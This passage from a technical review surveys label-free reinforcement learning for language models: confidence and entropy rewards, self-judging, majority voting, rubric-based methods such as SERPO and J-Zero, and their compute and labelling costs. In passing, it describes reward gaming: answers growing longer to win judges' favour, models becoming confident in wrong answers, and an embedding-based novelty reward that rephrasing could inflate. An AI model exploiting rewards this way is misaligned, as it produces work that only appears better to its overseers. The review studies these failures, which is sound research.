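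This still relies on human labels, because physicians had decided what a good response to each conversation should contain, and the model only had to recognise whether a response contained it. Even with these criteria, responses grew until they reached the limit of 6,144 tokens. They became more complete, but Ye and colleagues found them less concise, clear and readable.

### Confidence and good writing

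In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence reward on creative writing, for which it seems particularly unsuitable because the most predictable sentence is seldom the best. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on examples of good writing, then rewarded answers according to the average log-probability that the fine-tuned model gave their tokens. Compared with fine-tuning alone, this raised eight of nine scores on writing benchmarks, mostly by one to three points. The ninth score, for creative text generation, fell from 85.8 to 84.7.

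Rewarding confidence also pushed the model towards formulaic text. To find out why, the researchers had three strong language models pick out exceptional sentences from 10,000 outputs. Those sentences received an average reward of −1.11, slightly lower than the −1.08 for ordinary ones. Rewarding the best writing therefore can't explain the gains in benchmark scores, which perhaps came from fewer awkward or incoherent passages. The human-quality reference texts that Wang and colleagues included in each GRPO group may also have contributed.

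On general requests, entropy minimisation had little effect. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) trained three small models with RENT, the average-entropy reward, and had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare their answers from before and after training. The two instruction-tuned models won 50.5% and 51.7% of comparisons with their untrained versions, practically a tie. The third, a base Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, won 58.0%. But it also won 55.8% after training on scores from a randomly initialised network, so most of its gain may have had nothing to do with confidence. These results need some caution because Gorbett and Shirazi write in their limitations section that they did not run RENT, which contradicts their own table.

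Language models graded the outputs in nearly all these experiments on writing and general requests, and their grades may not match those of expert readers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that standard model judges systematically undervalued expert human writing compared with fluent model prose, even when they used generated marking criteria. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested small models from two families as judges of stories. Further training after pretraining barely increased their preference for predictable writing, but it led them to favour longer stories, and their judgments of which story was "more creative" no longer had a stable meaning.

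Human evaluation is rarer, but *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) includes it for creative writing. The paper tests SpyRL, a method that replaces judgments of quality with a game of telling identities apart, where the answers can be checked. SpyRL did best on both summarisation and creative writing, while two rival self-improvement methods gained far less.

### Predicting a person's values

Agarwal and colleagues tested entropy minimisation on a task where the correct answers depend on the individual. They used responses to the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about subjects such as social values, economics and science. The model read 52 statements describing one person's views, then chose which of several further statements that person would endorse. The training set had 70,200 questions about 900 people, and the test set had 5,400 questions about 200 others.

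Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 65.9% of the questions correctly before training. It scored 66.0% after either EM-FT or EM-RL-token, and 66.3% after EM-RL-sequence. With 5,400 questions, the standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, so none of these changes is distinguishable from zero.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to the model's confidence reflecting general assumptions from pretraining. A model may confidently predict what a religious farmer or a young engineer usually believes, but increasing that confidence doesn't help with a particular farmer who disagrees. The explanation is plausible, but they report no score for a model trained on the correct answers, so it is hard to tell whether confidence was a poor training signal or whether the 52 statements left little more to learn.

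## What self-evaluation costs in computation

Each round of self-improvement uses computation to write candidate answers, score them and update the model. Jiang and colleagues object that self-judging and entropy minimisation make the scoring computationally demanding. This is a fair criticism of self-judging, which can take several times as much computation as writing the answers. But an entropy score can take almost no extra computation if, during sampling, the software saves the numbers needed to calculate it.

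### Why judging costs more than measuring entropy

For every answer, a judge has to read the request, the marking scheme and the answer, and it usually writes out its reasons too. It often repeats this for the same answer. Yuan and colleagues needed twelve gradings for four answers, and SERL's pairwise method needs 24 comparisons for four.

Entropy minimisation uses probabilities that the model already computes as it generates text, so the software needs to save only one number per token, whether the score is trajectory-level or token-level entropy. If these numbers aren't saved, the model has to process every prompt and answer again to recover them. This second pass is faster than sampling, because a model can process existing text in parallel but has to generate new tokens one at a time.

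### A worked example

A language model performs roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and 6 for each token it trains on. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters writes 64 answers of 300 tokens each. The prompt and the marking scheme are 300 tokens each, so a judge reads 900 tokens per answer and writes a 200-token verdict. The embedding model for semantic voting has 110 million parameters. DPO makes four passes over one preference pair, the same number Jiang and colleagues used.

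| Step | Tokens processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 64 answers | 19,200 | $3.1\times10^{14}$ |
| Judging each answer once | 70,400 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ |
| Rereading each answer for its entropy | 38,400 | $6.1\times10^{14}$ |
| Embedding each answer | 19,200 | $4\times10^{12}$ |
| DPO on one pair | 6,000 | $2.5\times10^{14}$ |

Judging takes about 270 times as much computation as labelling by embedding, and rereading for entropy takes about 145 times as much. The gap is much smaller when generating the answers is included. Generation and labelling together take $1.4\times10^{15}$ operations with a judge and $3.1\times10^{14}$ with embeddings, a ratio of 4.6. Adding the DPO update reduces the ratio to 3. If the software saves the probabilities during sampling, entropy minimisation takes about as much computation as semantic voting.

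These estimates omit the extra computation that attention requires for long texts. They also count reading and writing as equal work, which understates the time a judge model takes to write explanations.

### What the labelling-time figure leaves out

Jiang and colleagues report that semantic voting takes between 0.1% and 5% as long as self-evaluation. The worked example gives similar figures, with embedding using 0.4% as much computation as judging and 0.7% as much as rereading. For a model with 1 billion parameters, these shares would rise to 3% and 5.5%, because the embedding model stays the same size while the judge shrinks.

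However, the 95% figure covers only the time needed to build preference pairs. Semantic voting's time did not grow with the size of the language model, so it cannot include the time to sample 64 answers, which would have grown. The figure also leaves out DPO training, which is the same for all three methods. A user who switched from self-judging to semantic voting would therefore save far less than 95% of the total computing time.

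The comparison with entropy minimisation also depends on the software. The large speed gap suggests that the researchers calculated entropy in a separate pass, although trajectory-level entropy requires saving only one number per sampled token. Better software could therefore remove semantic voting's speed advantage over entropy minimisation, but its advantage over self-judging would be harder to remove.

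Even semantic voting can require a lot of computation if it measures similarity with a cross-encoder, which reads two answers together instead of turning each into a vector. The number of passes then grows with the square of the number of answers. With 64 answers there are 2,016 pairs, and a cross-encoder with 110 million parameters would need about $2.7\times10^{14}$ operations to read them all once, nearly as many as writing the answers. Jiang and colleagues tried a much smaller cross-encoder, which matched the embedding models on Qwen-1.5B but barely improved Llama-1B.

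### Training costs of the entropy methods

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that training a 7-billion-parameter model took $1.0\times10^{17}$ operations with EM-FT, which lowers entropy directly, and $13.1\times10^{17}$ with each method that samples four rollouts per prompt. Those methods include both versions of EM-RL, majority voting, and GRPO with correct answers, so by this estimate, replacing the answer key with an entropy reward added no computation.

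Let $P$ be the number of parameters and $n$ the length of an answer. For each prompt, EM-FT samples one answer, which takes $2Pn$ operations, and trains on it, which takes $6Pn$, for a total of $8Pn$. The reinforcement learning methods sample four answers ($8Pn$), run the reference model on them ($8Pn$) and train on all four ($24Pn$), for a total of $40Pn$. EM-FT also stopped after 40 updates, compared with 100 for the others. The reinforcement learning methods therefore used five times as much computation per update and 2.5 times as many updates, which together account for a factor of 12.5.

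This ratio is more reliable than the totals. With the stated batch size of 512 and answers of 4,096 tokens, the formulas give $4.7\times10^{18}$ and $5.9\times10^{19}$ operations, about 45 times the published figures.

Some of EM-FT's reduction in computation lowers its accuracy. In a version with a KL penalty, sampling four answers per prompt instead of one raised average accuracy from 39.6% to 41.7% in mathematics and from 21.0% to 21.8% in programming.

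EM-INF, which lowers entropy during sampling, adds little computation, because adjusting about 150,000 logits per token takes far less than running a model with 7 billion parameters. On AMC competition problems, Agarwal and colleagues found that it matched a majority vote over four answers with about a third of the computation. But the vote was a weak baseline for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scoring 43.4%, below the 44.6% that greedy decoding scored with a single answer. EM-INF scored 45.8%, and an automatic temperature adjustment, which also adds little computation, scored 50.6%. EM-INF also helped less when the researchers combined it with voting over more samples, since lowering entropy makes the samples more alike.

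Reinforcement learning also wastes computation when the model turns out to be a poor candidate for it. He and colleagues propose a test that uses less computation, which trains each model on its own majority votes with settings that make it collapse quickly. Models that took longer to collapse tended to gain more from later training with correct answers. Testing seven models this way took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs. The test ends when fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate, which is hard to determine without correct answers, although He and colleagues describe the test as needing none.

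### Measured costs of judging

Judging also adds substantially to the computation in reinforcement learning, even though the update there uses every rollout. If the 64 answers in the worked example went through GRPO with a reference model, sampling and training would take about $1.5\times10^{15}$ operations. Judging each answer once would add 73% to that.

The measured compute for self-evaluation varies with the number of judgments and the hardware. Ye and colleagues used medical conversations that required about 44 judgments each, and the judge generated reasoning before every verdict. When the judge was a separate, frozen model, scoring took 70–80% of the time for each step, although the judge had as many GPUs as the training process. Letting the model grade its own responses shortened each step by up to 30% with the same number of GPUs, probably because the separate judge's hardware had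 been idle for part of each step. Self-judging can therefore take less GPU time than using an outside judge of the same size.

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) estimates that rubric-based rewards roughly double the computation needed for training. Methods that rewrite their rubrics during training need even more. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on medical conversations for 500 steps took 25.0 hours with fixed rubrics. The paper's own method, CoCA, would take an estimated 51.4 hours, and a rival that also revises rubrics an estimated 59.7. But CoCA needed only 22.5 hours to pass the final score of the fixed-rubric run, so it reached that score sooner even though its scoring takes more computation.

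### Shorter verdicts and cached prompts

Asking for a shorter verdict is the simplest way to reduce the computation a judge needs. In the worked example, cutting the verdict from 200 tokens to one saves only 18% of the operations, because the judge still reads 900 tokens per answer. The shorter verdict probably saves a larger share of the time, since generating tokens is slower than reading them.

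Caching reduces the computation needed for reading. If the marking scheme and the request come first in the judge's prompt, the software can process those 600 tokens once and reuse the result for all 64 answers. This would cut judging from $1.1\times10^{15}$ to $5.2\times10^{14}$ operations. With one-token verdicts, judging would take $3.2\times10^{14}$ operations, about as many as writing the answers.

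The saving depends on the order of the text, because a cache can reuse only the text before the first difference between prompts. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) puts the rubric after the answer, so its judges would have to process the rubric again for each new answer. When a judge checks one answer against eleven criteria separately, the answer should come before the criterion so that the cache can reuse it.

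Shorter verdicts can be less accurate. Ye and colleagues compared model judges with physicians using macro-F1, an agreement score where 1 is perfect. Qwen3-32B scored 0.670 when it reasoned first and 0.660 when it didn't, a small loss for a large reduction in generated text. The score of a larger Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, fell by 0.055.

*Score × Decoder* (2026) describes a method in which the model judges its own answer with a single token, either a tick or a cross. The score is the probability of the tick divided by that of the cross, so it can distinguish between two answers that would both get a tick.

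*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on answers to science questions, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. When Qwen3-8B wrote its verdicts, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.609. Comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" raised this to 0.756. The 1.7-billion-parameter version did poorly with both methods, scoring 0.443 and 0.449 respectively.

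*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids having the model reread its answer, because a separate self-verification step, according to the paper, doubles the inference computation for each sample. It trains the model to indicate whether its answer is right through the probability it gives to one otherwise unused token immediately after the answer. This needs at most one extra token per answer, or about $10^{12}$ operations in the worked example, fewer than the embedding model needs. But the model learns this signal from a program that checks mathematical answers, so the method still depends on correct answers and doesn't directly apply to a translation or a story.

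### Smaller judges and parallel judging

A smaller judge can sometimes produce a better model. Xie and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the internal state of Qwen3-1.7B and predict whether an answer met a criterion. When this classifier supplied the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter model, judging took 2.33 hours, compared with 24.98 hours when Qwen3-8B wrote out its verdicts. The model scored 0.643 after training with the small judge and 0.594 after training with the large one. Classifiers built on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models agreed slightly better with GPT-4o but led to worse training results, possibly because they gave so many answers nearly the same high score.

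The whole training run was only 1.26 times faster with the small judge, taking 8 hours 52 minutes instead of 11 hours 12 minutes. Many judgments run in parallel, so total judging time grows faster than elapsed time, and sampling and updating take as long as before. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, a lighter judge cut the scoring time per step from 60 to 18 seconds and slightly lowered the final score.

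Running judgments in parallel reduces waiting time but not computation. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes a method that makes four times as many judge calls as its baseline and trains a second role to write rubrics, yet takes only 78% longer. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round by judging finished attempts while others were still running.

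### The price of a label

Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions for 100 steps, using paid outside models as judges. The judges gave a single rating without an explanation. GPT-4o's ratings of 6,400 rollouts cost $18.42, or about 0.3 cents each. Using GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 together cost $4.46, of which GPT-4o-mini accounted for $0.99.

The model trained with the cheaper pair also scored higher on HealthBench, at 36.4% compared with 33.5% for the one trained with GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the evaluator, but the lead grew when a model from another family graded the same answers. Part of this lead came from discarding ratings on which the two judges strongly disagreed, so it doesn't mean that cheap judges are generally better. The pair took 2.06 seconds per batch, compared with 1.01 for GPT-4o-mini alone, because the software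 queried the judges one after the other.

Labels for training a judge can be even cheaper. Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 for the 3,766 GPT-4o labels for their small classifier, less than a tenth of a cent each. The study gives no price for human labels, because members of the research team checked 600 of GPT-4o's labels on a related dataset without extra payment.

As a rough comparison, a person paid $20 an hour who spent a minute on each answer would cost 33 cents per answer, over 100 times as much as GPT-4o. At that rate, grading all 6,400 rollouts would cost more than $2,000. But people don't have to label every rollout, because one correct answer to a mathematics problem can be used to check any number of attempts, while a judge has to grade each new attempt separately.

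## Ways to make self-evaluation more reliable

Researchers have tried to make self-evaluation more reliable by limiting the training, changing what the score measures, giving the judge a more structured task, and adding information from outside the model. Most tests use mathematics, but two recent judging methods, SERPO and J-Zero, are designed for open-ended requests.

### Training on a small set of problems

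Whether majority voting leads to collapse depends on the size of the training set. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 updates on random sets of 32 to 16,384 mathematics problems, and found that training was stable on sets of up to 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Every run used 32 problems per update, so the amount of training can't explain the difference. The model saw each problem in the smallest set 600 times and most of those in the largest set only once.

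He and colleagues suggest that a small training set makes the model overfit to particular problems without changing its general behaviour. After 600 updates, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits their explanation, but a twofold difference is small compared with the difference in outcome. They also measured the divergence only on the training problems, so it doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed on other problems.

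Test-time training, which TTRL uses, suits this limit because test sets are often small. When He and colleagues trained the same model on 40 AMC competition problems, both the voting reward and the true accuracy rose and then levelled off. The model also improved on AIME problems, which it had not trained on.

A model can avoid collapse and still learn wrong answers. Another experiment used 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After about 100 updates, every vote in training was wrong, and the model had only become more certain of its mistakes on these problems. Its scores on AIME and AMC still rose. The gains can't have come from correct labels, so they may have come from better formatting or solution habits, as with random rewards.

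The safe limit is between 128 and 512 problems for one small model and one type of reward. It could differ for a larger model or for a judge's grades.

### Stopping before the decline

If accuracy rises and then falls during training, the simplest remedy is to keep the version of the model from when accuracy was highest. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for the comparison models in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. With self-certainty as the reward, the best version of Qwen3-1.7B averaged 43.5% on twelve mathematics and science benchmarks, up from 39.2% before training. As training continued, the model's accuracy on the validation problems fell to zero while its self-certainty kept rising.

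The peak is hard to find without labels. The researchers chose the best version using problems with known answers, and the reward doesn't clearly show when accuracy is about to fall. In He and colleagues' run with 32 problems, agreement with the vote approached 100% without collapse, while on larger sets the same rise accompanied a fall in accuracy. A small labelled validation set is therefore valuable even if the model never trains on it. For summaries or stories, that set would have to contain human judgments.

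### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. propose a quick test for choosing which model to train. They train each candidate on its own majority votes and record the update at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate, which they call the Model Collapse Step. Even when the majority answer is wrong, a rollout that gives a different wrong answer is correctly denied a reward (a "lucky hit"), so accuracy normally falls this low only when nearly all the rollouts agree on wrong answers.

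Three of the seven models collapsed within 22 steps, while the other four lasted between 112 and 195 steps. The models that lasted longer generally improved more on AIME 2024 when trained with correct answers. Different batch settings or numbers of rollouts changed when the models collapsed, but they collapsed in largely the same order.

A common alternative is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. It works badly for multiple-choice questions, because 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time. He et al. found that the Model Collapse Step was also a better predictor than pass@k on AIME, which isn't multiple choice. But seven models and 30 AIME problems are limited evidence, and measuring the Model Collapse Step doesn't make a model's own scores more accurate.

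### Voting on rephrased questions

Several remedies still use majority voting but make it harder for one answer to dominate. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a method that compares answers across different wordings of a question. In He and colleagues' version, an answer earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to a rephrased one.

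In the earlier voting example, a wrong answer beat the right one by 40% to 35%. If the mistake came partly from the wording, the right answer might win by 45% to 30% on a rephrased question. Each answer would then earn one point, so training would no longer favour the wrong one. But rephrasing is unlikely to change the vote if the model lacks a fact or misunderstands a concept. A model that gave the same answer to every question would still earn both points.

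A second version of the method takes its pseudo-labels from a teacher, a separate copy of the model that is updated during training. This makes the labels less sensitive to the model's most recent changes. But if the teacher is updated from the model being trained, any lasting bias in that model will eventually reach the teacher too. A third version combines the teacher with rephrasing.

### Rewarding unusual reasoning

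*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) introduces EVOL-RL, which tries to prevent majority voting from making a model's solutions too similar. Rollouts that match the majority answer still receive higher rewards than those that don't. Within each group, the method gives more reward to solutions whose reasoning differs from the rest, as measured by an embedding model. It also encourages higher entropy and changes GRPO's limit on updates so that rare solutions with high rewards have more influence.

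Another version of the paper, *On the Evolution of Language Models without Labels*, reports results for Qwen3-4B-Base trained with EVOL-RL on AIME 2024 problems without answers. On AIME 2025, the model's accuracy with one attempt was 16.4%, compared with 4.6% after training on majority votes alone. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 37.9% at least once, compared with 18.5%. The 16-attempt result suggests that EVOL-RL preserved some of the variety that voting normally removes.

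Rewarding novelty doesn't change which answer the majority vote selects, so if the majority is wrong, the method rewards several different ways of reaching the same mistake. An embedding model may also treat unusual wording as unusual reasoning, which would let the language model easily raise its reward by rephrasing.

### Free-energy rewards

A wide split among the answers is a reason to trust the vote less. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*, build this into the reward. Their method, FREIA, takes its name from the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience. If $M$ different answers have frequencies $f_1,\dots,f_M$, the method calculates a weight for each answer and an overall level of agreement:

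$$w_i = \frac{f_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k f_k^{\alpha}},\qquad C = 1-\frac{-\sum_i w_i\log w_i}{\log M}$$

A rollout that gives answer $i$ then receives

$$R_i = C\cdot\mathbf 1[i\text{ wins the vote}] + (1-C)\tanh(-\log w_i)$$

The first term rewards the majority answer and the second rewards rare ones. As agreement increases, the first term counts for more.

The parameter $\alpha$ determines how readily training favours the majority answer. In the sum with eight attempts, five gave 42 and the other three each gave a different answer. At $\alpha = 1$, each 42 gets a reward of 0.56 and each of the others gets 0.75, so training favours the minority answers. At $\alpha = 2$, each 42 gets 0.71 and each of the others gets 0.33, so training favours 42. Neither setting uses information about which answer is correct.

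FREIA also changes how GRPO handles groups with lopsided rewards. If seven rollouts agree on an answer and get a higher reward than the eighth, GRPO normally gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65. FREIA measures the skewness of the rewards and reduces the rarer, more extreme advantages, so the eighth rollout's advantage shrinks to about −0.25. If the eighth answer is the correct one, training is then much less likely to suppress it.

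In mathematics, FREIA improved only slightly on majority voting. On six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct averaged 33.2% before training, 38.1% with majority voting and 38.5% with FREIA. When all the rollouts agree, FREIA gives the same reward as a majority vote, so it can't correct a mistake they all share.

### Gradient norms as a measure of confidence

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, reward answers that would change the model least if it trained on them. For each answer, their method, VIGOR, calculates the gradient $g$ of the average negative log-probability of the tokens. It scores the answer by $-\sqrt{T}\,\lVert g\rVert_2$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. It then ranks the scores within each group and assigns rewards by rank, from −1 for the lowest score to +1 for the highest.

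The square root corrects for answer length. Answers of about 250 tokens had an average gradient norm of 180, while those of about 1,000 tokens had a norm of 90, because gradients from different tokens partly cancel out. Multiplying by $\sqrt T$ gives roughly 2,850 in both cases. Without this correction, the model's answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed.

The calculation is new, but the signal is closely related to confidence. For one token, the gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted distribution minus a vector with a 1 for the token drawn. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the model draws the most likely token, the gradient's norm is 0.37. If they are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the norm is 0.037. The gradient for the model's parameters depends on this logit gradient, so predictable answers tend to score well.

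After training with VIGOR on 7,500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 69.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.5% after training with self-certainty and 67.1% after training with correct answers. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a general multiple-choice exam, fell from 47.2% to 43.1%, and by a similar amount with the other two rewards. Lu and colleagues later tested VIGOR on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where even the best version lowered the average score on their twelve benchmarks from 24.7% to 21.6%.

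### Selective internal feedback

Lu and colleagues suspected that averaging self-certainty over a whole answer hides its weak points. To test this, they ranked the tokens in each answer by certainty. Rewarding only the most certain tenth produced rapid gains and then a sharp decline, while rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the early improvement.

Selective internal feedback (SIF) compares answers at several points in the ranking. Suppose the average self-certainty at four points, from most to least certain, is 40, 15, 10 and 3 for one answer and 24, 17, 12 and 6 for another. The first has the higher overall average, but the second has higher self-certainty at three of the four points. If SIF requires three wins, the second answer wins. To earn a reward of 1, an answer must beat at least three-quarters of the others, which means six of the other seven in a group of eight.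 SIF excludes very short answers.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the twelve benchmarks, all of which have checkable answers. For every method except SIF, it shows the version with the best validation accuracy. The SIF scores come from the end of training.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Majority voting | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
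| Self-certainty | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Gradient norm | 21.6 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| SIF, final version | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

SIF's lead over self-certainty is good evidence that selective comparisons delay the decline, since SIF had no help from early stopping. SIF also did better than training with correct answers on both Qwen models. A confidence score can't identify right answers better than an answer key, so some of this gain must have another source. The averages also hide losses, such as the fall in Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.1% to 83.6%. A wrong answer that the model is consistently confident in can still win its comparisons.

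### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a vote on final answers will still reward that reasoning. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, introduced CORE-PO to address this. It asks the model whether the reasoning is correct and uses the probability of "true" as a score. It then scores the final answer the same way and uses the product of the two scores to form preference pairs for DPO. This combines self-judging with a confidence reward, because the model judges the text but the score is a probability.

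The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it writes one answer with greedy decoding. The MATH problems are the hardest in the set.

| Training signal | GSM8K | ARC | GPQA | MATH, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 84.5 | 32.4 | 22.6 |
| Written self-assessment | 85.2 | 86.2 | 34.3 | 19.8 |
| Agreement on the answer | 85.7 | 86.0 | 33.7 | 25.1 |
| Reasoning and answer | 86.8 | 87.5 | 35.5 | 24.6 |

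Scoring the reasoning helped on three of the four benchmarks but not on the hardest mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 49.6% with either form of confidence. This may be because mistakes in difficult reasoning are as hard for the model to recognise as to avoid.

In one version, the model scores each statement separately and averages the scores, which can hide a fatal error. If nine statements score 0.95 and one scores 0.20, the average is still 0.875, even though the low-scoring statement may make the whole solution invalid.

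### SERPO: rubrics that change during training

For open-ended requests, a model can judge answers against a rubric of specific criteria instead of relying on a general impression. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that writes a rubric for each question and revises it as the answers improve. One frozen copy of the starting model writes the criteria, and another judges whether each answer meets them. The score for a criterion is the probability the judge gives to "true", relative to "false".

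Each time a question comes up, the model writes eight answers. SERPO stores three that the current rubric clearly separates, labelled good, normal and bad. At every third visit, the rubric writer sees the stored answers and proposes up to five new criteria that might explain the differences. The usefulness of a criterion is

$$d = 4\,\mathrm{Var}(z)\cdot\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{C-D}{P}\Big)$$

where $z$ is its score for each stored answer. Of the $P$ pairs compared, $C$ is the number that the criterion places in the stored order and $D$ the number that it reverses. More useful criteria have more weight in the reward, and SERPO deletes those that remain among the least useful for three rounds.

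Wang and colleagues tested SERPO on 500 medical conversations from HealthBench, after training on the same conversations without the physicians' criteria. GPT-5.1 then graded the answers using those criteria. SERPO raised Qwen3-4B's score from 32.3 to 49.8. Another method, which rewarded answers for including claims made by at least half the rollouts, reached 43.7. Training with a stronger outside judge and the physicians' criteria reached 56.1, so SERPO achieved almost three-quarters of that gain without either.

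Revising the rubric also limited how much longer answers became. They grew to 1.38 times their original length with SERPO and to 2.29 times with fixed rubrics, which scored only 43.5. The gain transferred weakly to MedQA, a medical exam. Accuracy there rose from 53.8% to 54.7%, a difference close to the variation between evaluation runs.

SERPO mostly shifts the model's bias rather than removing it. Freezing the judge prevents its standards from drifting during training, but its initial preferences determine which answers count as good, and SERPO keeps only new criteria that agree with that ranking. In the bridge example, the rubric writer might propose checking the dates. If the judge misses the wrong date in summary C, all the summaries pass, so the criterion's scores have zero variance and SERPO will tend to delete it, even though it matters most. The HealthBench results show that the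 judge's preferences were useful overall, but the method cannot detect errors that the judge consistently misses.

### J-Zero: preferences from how answers were produced

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge without using the judge's own verdicts as labels. A Challenger writes difficult requests, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores the answers. The system labels the Judge's preference pairs using two assumptions. The first is that the Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer. The second is that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

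Chu and colleagues checked the assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. In the first round, Claude agreed with 87.9% of the labels based on roles but only 21.1% of those based on subtasks. Training used equal numbers of each, so Claude agreed with only about 55% of the labels overall, not much better than chance. Over ten rounds, agreement fell to about 66% on the role labels and rose to 70–80% on the subtask labels. The second assumption became reasonable only once the Solver could handle the subtasks.

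On three sets of open-ended tasks, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 9.6 to 20.8 when the Judge was updated, and it was still rising after ten rounds. With a frozen Judge, the model made about 60% of that gain before levelling off at 16.4. The frozen Judge was an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so the system began with outside information about human preferences, though it needed no further data. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved much less, from 17.0 to 17.3.

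J-Zero goes further than SERPO towards removing the Judge's bias, because its labels can contradict the Judge. But it replaces that bias with assumptions about how good answers are made. A Judge trained to prefer answers built from subtasks might learn to favour thoroughness even when a short reply would be better. However, the Judge's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on a test in which the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one, which counts against this concern.

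The two papers also report opposite effects from training the judge, which lowered SERPO's HealthBench score from 49.8 to 43.2 but raised J-Zero's scores. The experiments differ in many ways, but J-Zero's independent source of labels may partly explain the opposite results. Consistency methods such as CREAM have no independent source of labels.

### A small verifier trained on 200 labels

Human labels can be more useful for training a verifier than for training the model directly. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, started with 200 mathematics problems with known answers and 100,000 without. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct attempted the 200 problems, and the researchers marked its solutions right or wrong, then trained a second copy of the model to predict those marks.

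The verifier then checked solutions to the other 100,000 problems. Kato and colleagues kept the 2,911 solutions that it most confidently marked as correct, and trained the original model on these and the 200 labelled problems. Unlike in entropy minimisation, this confidence is in a judgement that the verifier learned to make from real answers.

| Training data | Accuracy on 500 test problems (%) |
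|---|---|
| None | 25.2 |
| 200 labelled problems | 26.6 |
| 200 labelled problems and 2,911 selected solutions | 30.1 |
| 3,000 labelled problems | 30.6 |

With 200 labels, the method nearly matched training on 3,000, or 15 times as many. But the researchers used another 500 labelled problems to decide when to stop training. If the comparison models used them too, the totals are 700 and 3,500 labels, a factor of five. The method's lead over training on 200 labels alone is about 17 test problems, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

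A verifier trained on so few examples may work only for similar problems. The model's mistakes will also change as it improves, so the verifier will need new labels. Kato and colleagues avoid the need for new labels by filtering the solutions only once.

### When the model checks its own arithmetic

A study by He and colleagues used Countdown puzzles to test whether a model could learn from its own checks. In these puzzles, a player must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 8 can make 45 as 3 × (7 + 8). Four numbers can be combined in up to 7,680 ways, counting equivalent expressions separately, but checking a proposed solution takes only a few steps.

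In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 4,000 number puzzles. Each model proposed an expression, then followed a second prompt to check whether the expression used each number once and reached the target, ending with "True" or "False". Both models became more accurate than when trained with trajectory-level entropy as the reward.

The paper is unclear about how the reward was computed. One passage says that the researchers used a program with the correct scoring rule "for reward score computation", which would make this ordinary training with verified answers. Another says that the model's verdict was the reward used during training. The second reading fits the results better, because reward accuracy fell around step 200 before recovering to above 50%, whereas rewards from the program would have been accurate throughout. The program probably supplied the reward for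 a comparison run and measured how often the model's verdicts were right.

He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward, but this label is misleading if the reward was the model's own verdict. Training updates the parameters that produce the verdict, so it can become less accurate or easier to exploit, as the temporary fall in accuracy suggests. A program that evaluates an expression stays equally reliable however the model changes.

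The method is promising because checking a Countdown solution is much easier than finding one. The verdict can therefore contain information that the model didn't use when it wrote the answer. An entropy reward, by contrast, measures only how predictable the answer was. The size of this advantage depends on the model as well as the puzzle. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two checking prompts, the one with more detailed steps and an instruction not to look for a new solution. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

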